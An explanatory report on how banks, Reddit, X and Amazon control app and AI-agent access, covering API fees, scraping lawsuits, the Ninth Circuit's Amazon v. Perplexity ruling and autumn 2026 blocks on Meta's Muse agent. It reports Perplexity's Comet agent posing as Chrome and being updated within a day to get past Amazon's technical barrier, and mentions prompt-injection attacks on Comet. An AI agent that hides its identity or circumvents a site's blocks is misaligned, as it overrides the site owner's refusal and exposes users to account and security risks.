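### JPMorgan names a price

American banks have adopted APIs without waiting for a law to require them. In 2018, Plaid agreed to reach Chase accounts through the bank's secure API, in a deal that JPMorgan Chase (2018) called a milestone for protecting customers' data. By June 2025, JPMorgan was receiving 1.89 billion data requests a month, two thirds of what all nine British banks handled a year later. APIs can therefore spread widely without a legal duty.

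They can also become expensive. In July 2025, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would start charging for data they had typically received for free, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's data-sharing deal with Plaid legitimizes fee model* cites a CNBC estimate that the first price list could have cost Plaid $300 million a year. Even if Plaid had made all of those 1.89 billion monthly requests, it would have paid more than a cent for each.

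Plaid agreed in September to pay JPMorgan, and neither company would disclose the amount, Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025) reported. Other aggregators followed. JPMorgan accepted less than it first asked for and made concessions on how it would handle requests, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025). By April 2026, its agreements covered all the aggregator traffic on its APIs, American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reported.

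Some aggregators still scrape data instead of using an API. In October 2025, Wells Fargo twice demanded that an aggregator called Trustly stop scraping its customers' data. Wells Fargo and another bank, PNC, told Trustly to get the data through the official API of their chosen supplier, Akoya, a data network that large banks partly own. Trustly took down Wells Fargo's logos, as the bank had also demanded, but had not stopped scraping by April 2026.

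Akoya wants the CFPB to ban screen scraping and let banks charge reasonable fees for API access. If the bureau did both, an app that couldn't agree on a price with a bank would have no lawful way to serve that bank's customers. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would instead require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, but banks couldn't block scraping for customers who hadn't opted out. Scraping is less secure than using an API, but keeping it available would continue to limit what banks could charge for API access.

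### Reddit and X raise the price

Reddit and X had no general duty to give outside apps access, and in 2023 both quickly changed the terms of their official APIs.

In January 2023, Twitter (now X) cut off independent apps for reading and posting, then rewrote its developer rules to forbid them. In February, it announced that it would end free access to its API. The new free tier was mainly for posting. Developers could read 10,000 posts a month for $100 or, from May, a million for $5,000. Larger volumes required an enterprise contract, which *Wired* reported would start at $42,000 a month.

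Academic researchers could previously collect 10 million posts a month for free. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that Reuters reported in November 2023, researchers described more than 100 studies they had cancelled, suspended or moved to other platforms. They had used the official API and followed its conditions, but this did not protect them when the conditions changed.

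Reddit announced its own API charges in April 2023 and settled on $0.24 per 1,000 calls. Christian Selig, who made a popular Reddit app called Apollo, calculated that the seven billion requests Apollo had made in a month would have cost about $1.7 million, or $20 million a year. An average user made 344 requests a day, which would cost about $2.50 a month. Selig said that the image-hosting site Imgur charged $166 for 50 million calls, for which Reddit would charge $12,000.

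Developers learned the price about 30 days before they had to start paying it. Thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest, but Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities and kept a free tier for light use. It also cut off Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that many researchers relied on, and later restored it only for moderators.

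### Scraping and the lawsuits that followed

A site's web pages remain after its API closes, and companies that sell scraped data offered a way around the new prices. In July 2023, X limited how many posts people could read in a day, and its owner, Elon Musk, blamed "extreme levels of data scraping". The same month, X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells public web data it has collected and tools for collecting it.

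Judge William Alsup, in California, dismissed X's complaint in May 2024. X had not shown that Bright Data's visits had done real harm to its servers. Its claims over the copying and selling of posts also failed. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that X couldn't use its terms of service to create a private right over public posts that federal copyright law had not given it. He warned that letting social networks control public data in this way could create "information monopolies". In November 2024, he let X revive its claims that the scraping had impaired its servers, but not its claims over the copying.

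Another California judge had ruled for Bright Data in January 2024, in a case that Meta brought. The judge interpreted Facebook's and Instagram's terms of service as allowing people who weren't logged in to scrape public pages. Neither ruling would help a personal agent much, because cancelling an order or reading a bank balance requires a login.

In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on other legal theories, including breach of contract, unjust enrichment and interference with its property. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit had already licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI, so it could point to a market price for what it said Anthropic had taken.

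In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that supply scraped data or the means to collect it, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It accused the three of evading Google's bot defences to take Reddit posts from its search results. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. Reddit relied on a federal law against circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. That may help it avoid the problem that defeated X's claims, since it isn't using its own terms to claim a right in users' posts. But the claim is unusual because the protections belonged to Google.

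The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to give qualifying researchers access to public data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its terms of service barred these researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. A platform's ban on scraping may therefore be invalid for a particular group even if it applies to everyone else.

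### Why the toll gate is a problem for an API-first rule

Nine trade groups for financial technology, retail and related industries wrote to the CFPB in July 2026 to oppose bank fees for data access. They said large banks would be "using consumer data as the toll gate", which describes what happens when a platform controls the only acceptable way in. In the letter, reproduced in the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Acting Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) Director Russell Vought* (2026), the groups also accused large banks of already throttling access. The groups represent companies that would pay the fees, but their argument can be judged separately from that interest.

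Suppose a budgeting app earns $5 a year from each customer, and scraping a bank's site costs it $2 of that, including repairs and legal risk. If the bank charges $3 for its API, the app will scrape instead, so the bank can't charge much more than $2. If the app has promised to use only official APIs, the bank can charge nearly $5 for the same API.

An agent that follows the strict rule, to use the official API or stop, has made that promise. One agent's choice hardly matters to a bank, but if the makers of all the popular agents built in this rule, platforms would know that no agent had an alternative. They could then raise the price of the API or close it to any agent that competed with their products.

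British banks must give qualified firms basic API access without charge, so a bank gains nothing from knowing that an app will use only its API. This requirement makes a strict preference for APIs both safe and easy to follow in Britain.

| Data | Duty to provide access | Price of the API | Permitted alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts in the EU | Yes, to authorised firms | None for basic access | Customer pages during a fault, unless exempt |
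| Chase accounts in the US | On the books, but the CFPB can't enforce it | Undisclosed, set by contract | None guaranteed |
| Reddit posts, 2023 | None | $0.24 per 1,000 calls above a free tier | None for commercial apps |
| X posts, 2023 | Only to some researchers in the EU | $100 to $42,000 a month and up | None for most users |

It is hard to say how strong the effect has been. JPMorgan lowered its prices in negotiation, which is consistent with aggregators having some leverage, but the threat of scraping was only one possible source of it. The CFPB's ban on fees also had not been repealed, and JPMorgan's customers would have been angry if their payment apps had stopped working. Apollo had much less leverage and closed.

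The argument explains why an app would benefit from being able to scrape, but its supporters tend to overlook that this bargaining advantage doesn't give the app permission. An agent that scrapes Chase's website to keep API fees low is still using an account on terms the bank hasn't agreed to, and it exposes the customer to all the old risks of shared passwords. Europe responded by making a second route lawful and requiring whoever uses it to identify themselves. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued in comments on the American rule that, without lasting public rules, private deals between banks and aggregators would harm competition and prolong screen scraping.

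### The platforms' reply

Platforms answer that somebody has to pay for an API. Banks build and secure the connections, and aggregators profit from them. According to an internal JPMorgan memo quoted by CardRates, aggregators pulled data several times a day even when customers weren't using the app, "massively taxing our systems". PaymentsJournal's *Plaid Agrees to Pay JPMorgan Chase Fees to Access Data* reported that customers had started only a small fraction of the 1.89 billion monthly requests. JPMorgan told Reuters that charges would encourage "more responsible data access behaviours", according to BIIA's *Industry fears fees will hand advantage to incumbents over challengers*.

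This is a good argument for discouraging wasteful requests. A personal agent that checks a balance every few minutes would waste more of them than any budgeting app. But banks can discourage them with a limit instead of a price. The EU's technical standards allow an app up to four requests a day when the customer isn't actively asking for the data, unless the bank agrees to more. The customer's own requests don't count towards the limit. The CFPB's reported plan, with a free allowance and then a fee, falls between the two approaches. The trade groups object to that too, saying many products need data in real time.

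FDATA, which represents data companies, replies that banks already recover these costs through account fees, lending and card charges, as they do the cost of running a website. It also says that no open banking system lets banks charge for access that a customer has authorised. In their letter, the trade groups claim only that nearly every G7 country has taken a no-fee approach to basic data. Because JPMorgan's contracts are secret, outsiders cannot compare its fees with its costs.

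The platforms' privacy concerns have precedent. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, began with an app that used Facebook's official API as Facebook then allowed. Facebook responded by restricting the API. Banks likewise worry that they would be blamed for leaks at companies they hadn't chosen. PYMNTS's *Open Banking's Price Tag* found this concern recorded in the CFPB's own notice. Judge Reeves faulted the bureau for giving too little weight to the combined security risk.

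Reddit makes a narrower privacy claim that is easier to check. It says it notifies licensed partners when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete their copies, while scrapers get no notice. This is a benefit of the official route, but it doesn't require a fee, because Reddit could send the same notices to researchers who paid nothing.

The complaint about free riding is strongest where an outside product replaces the platform's own. Apollo's users read posts from Reddit's servers without seeing Reddit's advertisements, and an AI company that trains on those posts may answer questions that would otherwise have brought people to the site. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company shouldn't have to give that value to the world's largest companies for free. But Reddit's users wrote the posts and volunteers moderated them without pay, which weakens its claim.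 A bank's claim over account data is weaker still, because the person requesting the balance is the account holder.

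## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is accessing the site

European law lets bank customers give an outside firm access to their accounts whether or not the bank agrees, but American shoppers have no such right over their online store accounts. In 2025, Perplexity's browser, Comet, began buying things through customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's agreement. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress wrote to punish hackers.

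On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California and eight other states, sided with Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges thought Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, because the customers had accessed them.

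### How Comet buys a toaster

Judge Milan Smith described how Comet, Perplexity's browser, works in the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer who is signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a toaster for under $100. The browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The Assistant carries them out, the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

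Smith took part of this description from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The EFF, a digital-rights group, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations supported Perplexity. They stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and that the customer's password and login cookie stay on the customer's machine. But if the Assistant is working on a page that shows an address or past orders, Perplexity can receive those details in the screenshot.

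### What Amazon told Perplexity

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, traced the dispute to November 2024. An earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro, had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached an agreement.

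In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent operating in its store while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. On 19 August, Amazon added a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon complained twice more to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, in September. Kaba's letter of 31 October set a three-day deadline, and Amazon sued in November.

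Much of this is one side's account, but Smith stated Amazon's refusals as background facts. Amazon told Srinivas before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this after the release.

Smith treated Perplexity's decision not to send an identifying user-agent string as central to the dispute. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance through that string, and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet did not identify itself, and it went beyond the public parts of the site. But identifying the Assistant in the string would also have let Amazon block it, and Amazon had already said it would not allow the Assistant on its site.

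The companies disagree on several points that affect how bad Perplexity's conduct looks:

| Point | Amazon | Perplexity | The appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update after the August barrier | Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string to get back in | Disputes this | Noted the dispute and didn't resolve it |
| Where the agent acts | On Perplexity's system, by way of the user's computer | On the user's computer | Accepted that Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly |
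| Danger to customers' data | Several researchers found security flaws | It has fixed them, and Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce them | Called Amazon's evidence limited |

### The March injunction

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, either without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information by doing so. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Amazon must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It also sued under a similar California law.

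With a trial still a long way off, Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out until then. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The time Amazon's staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet cost well over $5,000. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Injunction Could Change the Future of Agentic Commerce*, the order barred Perplexity from password-protected Amazon accounts and required it to destroy Amazon data. Chesney delayed the order for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, so it probably never took effect.

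McCarthy objected in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that Chesney's short written order did not address whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant using borrowed credentials. Chesney treated the customer's permission as irrelevant once Amazon had refused permission, which was a fair reading of the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases.

The appeal judges didn't seem eager to disagree with her. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that at the June hearing the judges were sceptical of Perplexity's comparison with Safari and Chrome, and had trouble with both sides' arguments.

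### Why the court named the customer

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that the word refers to people and organisations, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". That alone didn't clear Perplexity, since a company can use a tool to break into a computer. The court therefore had to decide who was using the Assistant when it clicked on Amazon's pages.

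Smith used the Supreme Court's definition of "access", which is entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. Perplexity receives pictures from the customer's computer and sends instructions back to it. Smith held that these activities, by themselves, didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers, which the customer entered with the Assistant's help.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone saying that Apple is accessing Amazon. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide what to do next. With the Assistant, the customer asks for a toaster, and software on Perplexity's servers then directs the agent around the store. In a filing summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that the agent does the sending and receiving, even if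 the traffic passes through the user's computer.

This is Amazon's best argument on the statute. Smith acknowledged the instructions but explained little about why supplying them doesn't count as accessing the site. The ruling depends more on which computer contacted Amazon and who assigned the task than on who chose the clicks.

The court's second reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule matters in a civil suit under the CFAA because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Smith also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who asked it to shop could be guilty of helping. He doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people for using a browser to buy things from their own accounts.

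The ruling on California's law is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Instructions that lead to a click on Amazon's site arguably cause such input. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader but held that the question was still which person accessed the site or caused the access, and again concluded that it was the customer.

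Because Amazon was unlikely to win, it needed strong evidence of harm to keep its injunction, and the court didn't find any. Amazon's witnesses had said that the Assistant "may not select the best price", but that injury is speculative and would fall mainly on customers who chose to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

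### What the earlier cases settled

Amazon relied most on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop. The court held Power liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after that letter, even though its users had consented.

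Perplexity had also carried on after Amazon refused. Smith wrote that the cases differed "in several respects" but numbered only one difference, that the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussing the point, that Power accessed Facebook. He conceded that the earlier opinion implied Power had reached Facebook's servers. McCarthy offers a better distinction on the facts. Power copied Facebook users' information into a competing service and used their networks to advertise itself, while a Comet user is still shopping at Amazon.

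The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. If a developer accesses a platform's computers after the platform has refused permission, the customer's permission probably still can't protect the developer. Perplexity avoided that problem only because the court found that it had not accessed Amazon's computers.

Perplexity's preferred case was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded what Facebook sent to users during their ordinary browsing and passed it to BrandTotal. The judge held that collecting data from a user's computer wasn't accessing Facebook's computers. Smith didn't consider this a perfect match either, because the Assistant moves around the site, while the extension only recorded what Facebook sent to users.

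Two better-known cases mattered less than one might expect. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant was paid to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the CFAA covers people who enter areas that are off limits to them, but not people who use permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down.

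In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied that comparison to scraping. Public LinkedIn profiles had no gate, so a company that scraped them was unlikely to be accessing them "without authorization", even after LinkedIn told it to stop. The EFF argued that the same reasoning protects Comet on Amazon's product pages, which anyone can see, and that a public page doesn't become private because the visitor is logged in. This argument would help an agent compare products but not cancel an order, because order pages require a login.

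Smith used *Van Buren* for its definition of access and *hiQ* for its account of what Congress was trying to stop. He did not decide whether Amazon's gate was up or down. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) says the decision "turned on who went through the gate".

### The shopper's right to delegate

Comet's defenders argue that people who are allowed to buy a toaster or cancel an order on Amazon by hand shouldn't need Amazon's approval to have software do it in the same account. They see the agent as a more capable browser, and say that shops have never been able to choose their customers' browsers.

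In 2020, Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their product changed how Facebook looked to its users. The EFF cited this threat and warned that a platform with the power to block such products could also ban password managers or the screen readers that blind people use.

Researchers and journalists also worry that if a platform's refusal were enough to make an automated visit a crime, platforms could forbid studies of their own conduct. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that most automated research does nothing a patient person couldn't do by hand. One example in the EFF's brief was a study of Amazon by the news organisation ProPublica, which used software that imitated a shopper and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many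 customers.

The defenders also doubt Amazon's motives. Amazon sells advertising alongside its products and has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus. An agent with clear instructions ignores sponsored results. When Amazon sued, Perplexity said the company was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Customer Experience Dive. Even if that were Amazon's only motive, it wouldn't settle whether customers should be able to override Amazon's refusal, but it is a good reason to be careful about letting Amazon enforce that refusal with a criminal statute.

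### Amazon's right to refuse

Amazon's case is stronger as an argument about running a shop than about hacking. Amazon has to protect millions of accounts from fraud, partly by checking whether a person or a program is behind each request. Kaba argued that Amazon can't use this check when an agent passes as Chrome. If a customer complains about an order they never meant to place, Amazon may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent made the mistake.

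The security concern has a real basis. Brave had published its Reddit attack on Comet two months before Kaba's letter, and the letter cited attacks by other researchers. Kaba also complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. The EFF says passwords stay on the user's machine, which addresses part of this complaint, though a company can change its current design more easily than the rights it has reserved.

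Agents also cost Amazon money. Its advertisers pay only for views by people, so it has to build systems that detect agents and avoid charging advertisers for their views, according to the complaint quoted by RetailWire. Detection would be cheap if agents identified themselves. Kaba's letter also gave smaller examples of harm to customers. Comet didn't offer them the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way, and people who had bought through Perplexity's own accounts in 2024 could have trouble returning things.

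Publishers have similar interests because they also keep content behind logins. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, supported Amazon and accused Perplexity of misrepresenting its agent's identity, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026). Trade groups for retailers and airlines also filed briefs.

It's hard to defend a program that pretends to be something else. Even McCarthy, who is critical of Amazon's case, wants the law to protect "disclosed, user-directed software", and by Amazon's account Comet was user-directed but not disclosed. But as long as Amazon blocks agents that identify themselves, developers have little reason to make them do so, and Amazon's seemingly modest demand for identification amounts to a veto over their access.

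Europe's payment rules require an outside firm to identify itself to the bank, but the bank can't turn it away for doing so. American courts can't create that arrangement by interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). They can only decide whether an unwelcome agent's access violates the Act.

### Contracts, servers and autonomy

Smith said the court was not setting general rules for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The court also left open whether Perplexity had authorisation and whether Amazon's costs counted as losses under the statute.

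In a footnote, he added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. A customer who uses an undisclosed agent may therefore be breaking a contract, and Amazon could close the account or, in principle, sue. In the dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn, for example, hiQ had success under the CFAA, but a trial judge ruled in November 2022 that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

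It is less clear that Amazon's terms bind Perplexity. Kaba said Perplexity had breached them, but the accounts Comet uses belong to customers. Perplexity presumably accepted the terms itself, though, when it opened accounts for Buy with Pro. Amazon might also argue that Perplexity induces customers to break their own agreements, which would be one of the tort claims the court did not rule on.

The ruling also raises the question of whether Amazon could accuse customers of unauthorised access, if they are the ones accessing the site. The law professor Eric Goldman asks this in comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A customer with a valid password seems safe after *Van Buren*, since they are entitled to enter their own account. But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy can make access unauthorised without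 any technical barrier. In August 2025 Amazon did put up a technical barrier, which stopped the agent but let the same customer in by hand. No court has decided whether that barrier made the customer's access through the agent unauthorised.

Agents that run on their developer's servers are in a weaker legal position than Comet. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, for example, uses a browser in the cloud, so its requests to a shop come from a machine that the customer doesn't own. Smith's observation that Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon wouldn't apply to such a product, and *Power Ventures* would be a closer precedent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that direct contact with a site's servers, or greater autonomy, could still make a developer liable. Buy with Pro would probably have been an easier case for Amazon, because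 the accounts were Perplexity's own.

This gives developers a reason to run agents on users' own computers, which lowers the developers' legal risk but may increase the users' security risk. A local browser often holds all the user's logins, as Comet did in the Reddit attack, whereas a fresh browser in the cloud can hold only the login needed for one task.

The more autonomy an agent has, the harder it is to tell who is accessing the site. A customer who asks for a particular toaster has plainly directed the purchase, but one who tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked may not know which shop it will visit next month, or that it will visit one at all. The court left open the possibility that Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to be entering Amazon's servers itself. Goldman calls this threshold an "undefined and currently invisible line". He draws a comparison with a 2007 case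 that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which he understands to have supplied ticket brokers with buying software and helped route their requests. It's uncertain how much ongoing help Perplexity could provide before it counted as accessing the site itself.

### Back to the trial court

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). It also said that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. In its first argument, Amazon treated the visitor's identity as a question of fact, whereas Smith had treated it largely as a question of what "access" means. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

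The case has gone back to Chesney. In May, before the appeal ruling, she set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to Miller (2026), in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*. An Everything-PR article updated on 29 November cites unnamed commentators who say Amazon has since amended its complaint, but it doesn't say how. A contract or tort claim would be the obvious addition. Amazon could also try to prove that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the first record showed, since the Ninth Circuit judged only how likely Amazon was to win on that record.

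### A lawful visit to a page that bars agents

Suppose the shopper with the wrong shoes had bought them from Amazon. Amazon has no API for shopping, so an agent following the strict rule would stop and send a link to the order. An agent following the conditional rule would do the same once that rule also requires the platform's permission, because the order page is behind a login and Amazon's terms limit agents to public pages. An agent that considered only whether its maker might be violating the CFAA would sign in and cancel the order.

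Much of the ruling depends on whose computer sends the request. It doesn't concern the kind of interface or the platform's permission, so it is a poor guide to choosing between an API and an interface built for people. The same reasoning might protect the maker of an agent that calls an undocumented endpoint from the user's own machine, but might not protect the maker of one that opens an ordinary page from the cloud. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to block agents by technical means, as it did with the personal agent Muse that autumn.

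Amazon's terms allow an agent to compare toasters if it identifies itself and stays on the public pages. Perplexity had fewer options than other companies because Amazon had refused access to its products by name.

If an agent signs in anyway, the main legal risk shifts to the shopper. Perplexity succeeded by showing that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, and the customer also agreed to Amazon's terms. If Amazon closes the account, the shopper could lose their order history and any returns in progress, all for a slightly faster purchase. Few shoppers will have read the clause about agents, so an agent that knows a site bars it should say so before asking for the login.

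## Muse and other personal agents turned away in autumn 2026

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, runs on Meta's computers, unlike Comet, the browser in Amazon's lawsuit, which runs on the customer's computer. Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks, and by mid-October two financial companies, an airline and a review site were also turning agents away.

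### How Muse works

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. It holds the agent, a browser and the user's data. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that people message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it keeps working after they close the app. Muse can open web pages, fill in forms and negotiate over a bill.

Muse signs in to accounts with passwords from secure storage on the machine. Meta says Muse can use these passwords without seeing them, even if the user typed one into the browser. This should make it harder for a prompt injection to steal a password, but a misled agent could still misuse an account after signing in. For purchases, Stripe's payment service Link can create a single-use card number, so the shop never gets the real one.

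Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from the Sentinel, a second agent that runs separately on the same machine. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything, or limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. It doesn't ask about everything, because Meta's executives, like OpenAI, worried that users would approve requests by reflex. Users can also view a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

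These safeguards all protect the user, but none of them checks whether a website's owner wants Muse there. Meta's launch statement also doesn't mention telling websites that their visitor is an agent.

OpenAI released a competitor, Dots, around 2 October. *What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026) describes Dots as always-on agents in ChatGPT, so they resemble Muse in that respect. OpenAI was already giving ChatGPT Work users an 8 GB cloud server, the same size as Muse's (Reece, *Muse's mission*, 2026). Dots ran into the same obstacles as Muse, according to *The next hurdle for AI agents* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from 6 October.

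### Amazon's block

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely, Bishop reported for GeekWire (*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

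Muse's design could raise all three concerns. Meta's servers hold the passwords of many Amazon customers, which makes them an attractive target for thieves. When Muse opens a customer's order page, software run by Meta, which competes with Amazon in advertising, can read the customer's purchases. Meta says it doesn't share data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems, but it trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out. Amazon had demanded the same transparency from Perplexity a year earlier. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with.

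Amazon also has the same commercial motive as in its dispute with Perplexity. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) expects other retailers that sell advertising and extra purchases to resist agents too. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys products from other brands' websites, so the company doesn't object to shopping agents in general. And if Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, as TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported, it isn't objecting only to what Muse did. Shopify, which earns its money from merchants, welcomed Muse, and Meta plans to add Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay.

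Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer using it. Perplexity had made a similar argument about Comet, saying that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

Meta would probably have a weaker case in court than Perplexity, because Muse's browser contacts Amazon from Meta's own servers. But Amazon doesn't need to win a lawsuit to block an agent it can detect.

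### Why other companies refused

On 17 October, The Verge reported that several more companies were refusing agents (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*). Some of the companies' reasons are much clearer than others.

| Company | What happens to agents | Main reason | What might let them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank tries to block them from accounts | Security | An API that doesn't need the customer's password |
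| Charles Schwab | The broker blocks them from accounts | Security | Probably the same |
| Yelp | Only those that pay for a data licence may enter | Payment | A fee |
| Delta | They can't book tickets | Probably control of the sale | A booking system for agents |
| Walmart | Checks for bots stop some of them | Accident | A way to recognise permitted agents |

JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, gave the most detailed explanation during the bank's October results. According to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, Barnum said that some agents move money by using shared passwords and reading the screen, which he called unsafe. Customers who share their passwords may also be liable for what the agent does. Jamie Dimon had made the same point about data aggregators ten years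 earlier. Agents add the risk of an unintended payment, which is more serious than a wrong grocery order because it could cost someone their savings.

The banks' concern became more pressing in November. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation into reports that Muse showed users other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). If the reports are true, Muse failed to keep each user's data on a separate machine, as Meta had promised. JPMorgan, which charges aggregators for its API, also has a financial interest in closing the free route through its website.

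Yelp's refusal is the easiest to resolve. People come to Yelp to read reviews, and if agents read the reviews for them, Yelp may have nobody to show ads to. Neely considers Yelp's position a matter of price rather than principle.

Delta's reason is less certain. The airline told TechCrunch that it has no integration for booking tickets through outside agents, but it didn't confirm whether it deliberately blocks particular ones. It's plausible that Delta wants to control the sale so it can also sell seats, bags and its loyalty scheme, but it hasn't given that as a reason.

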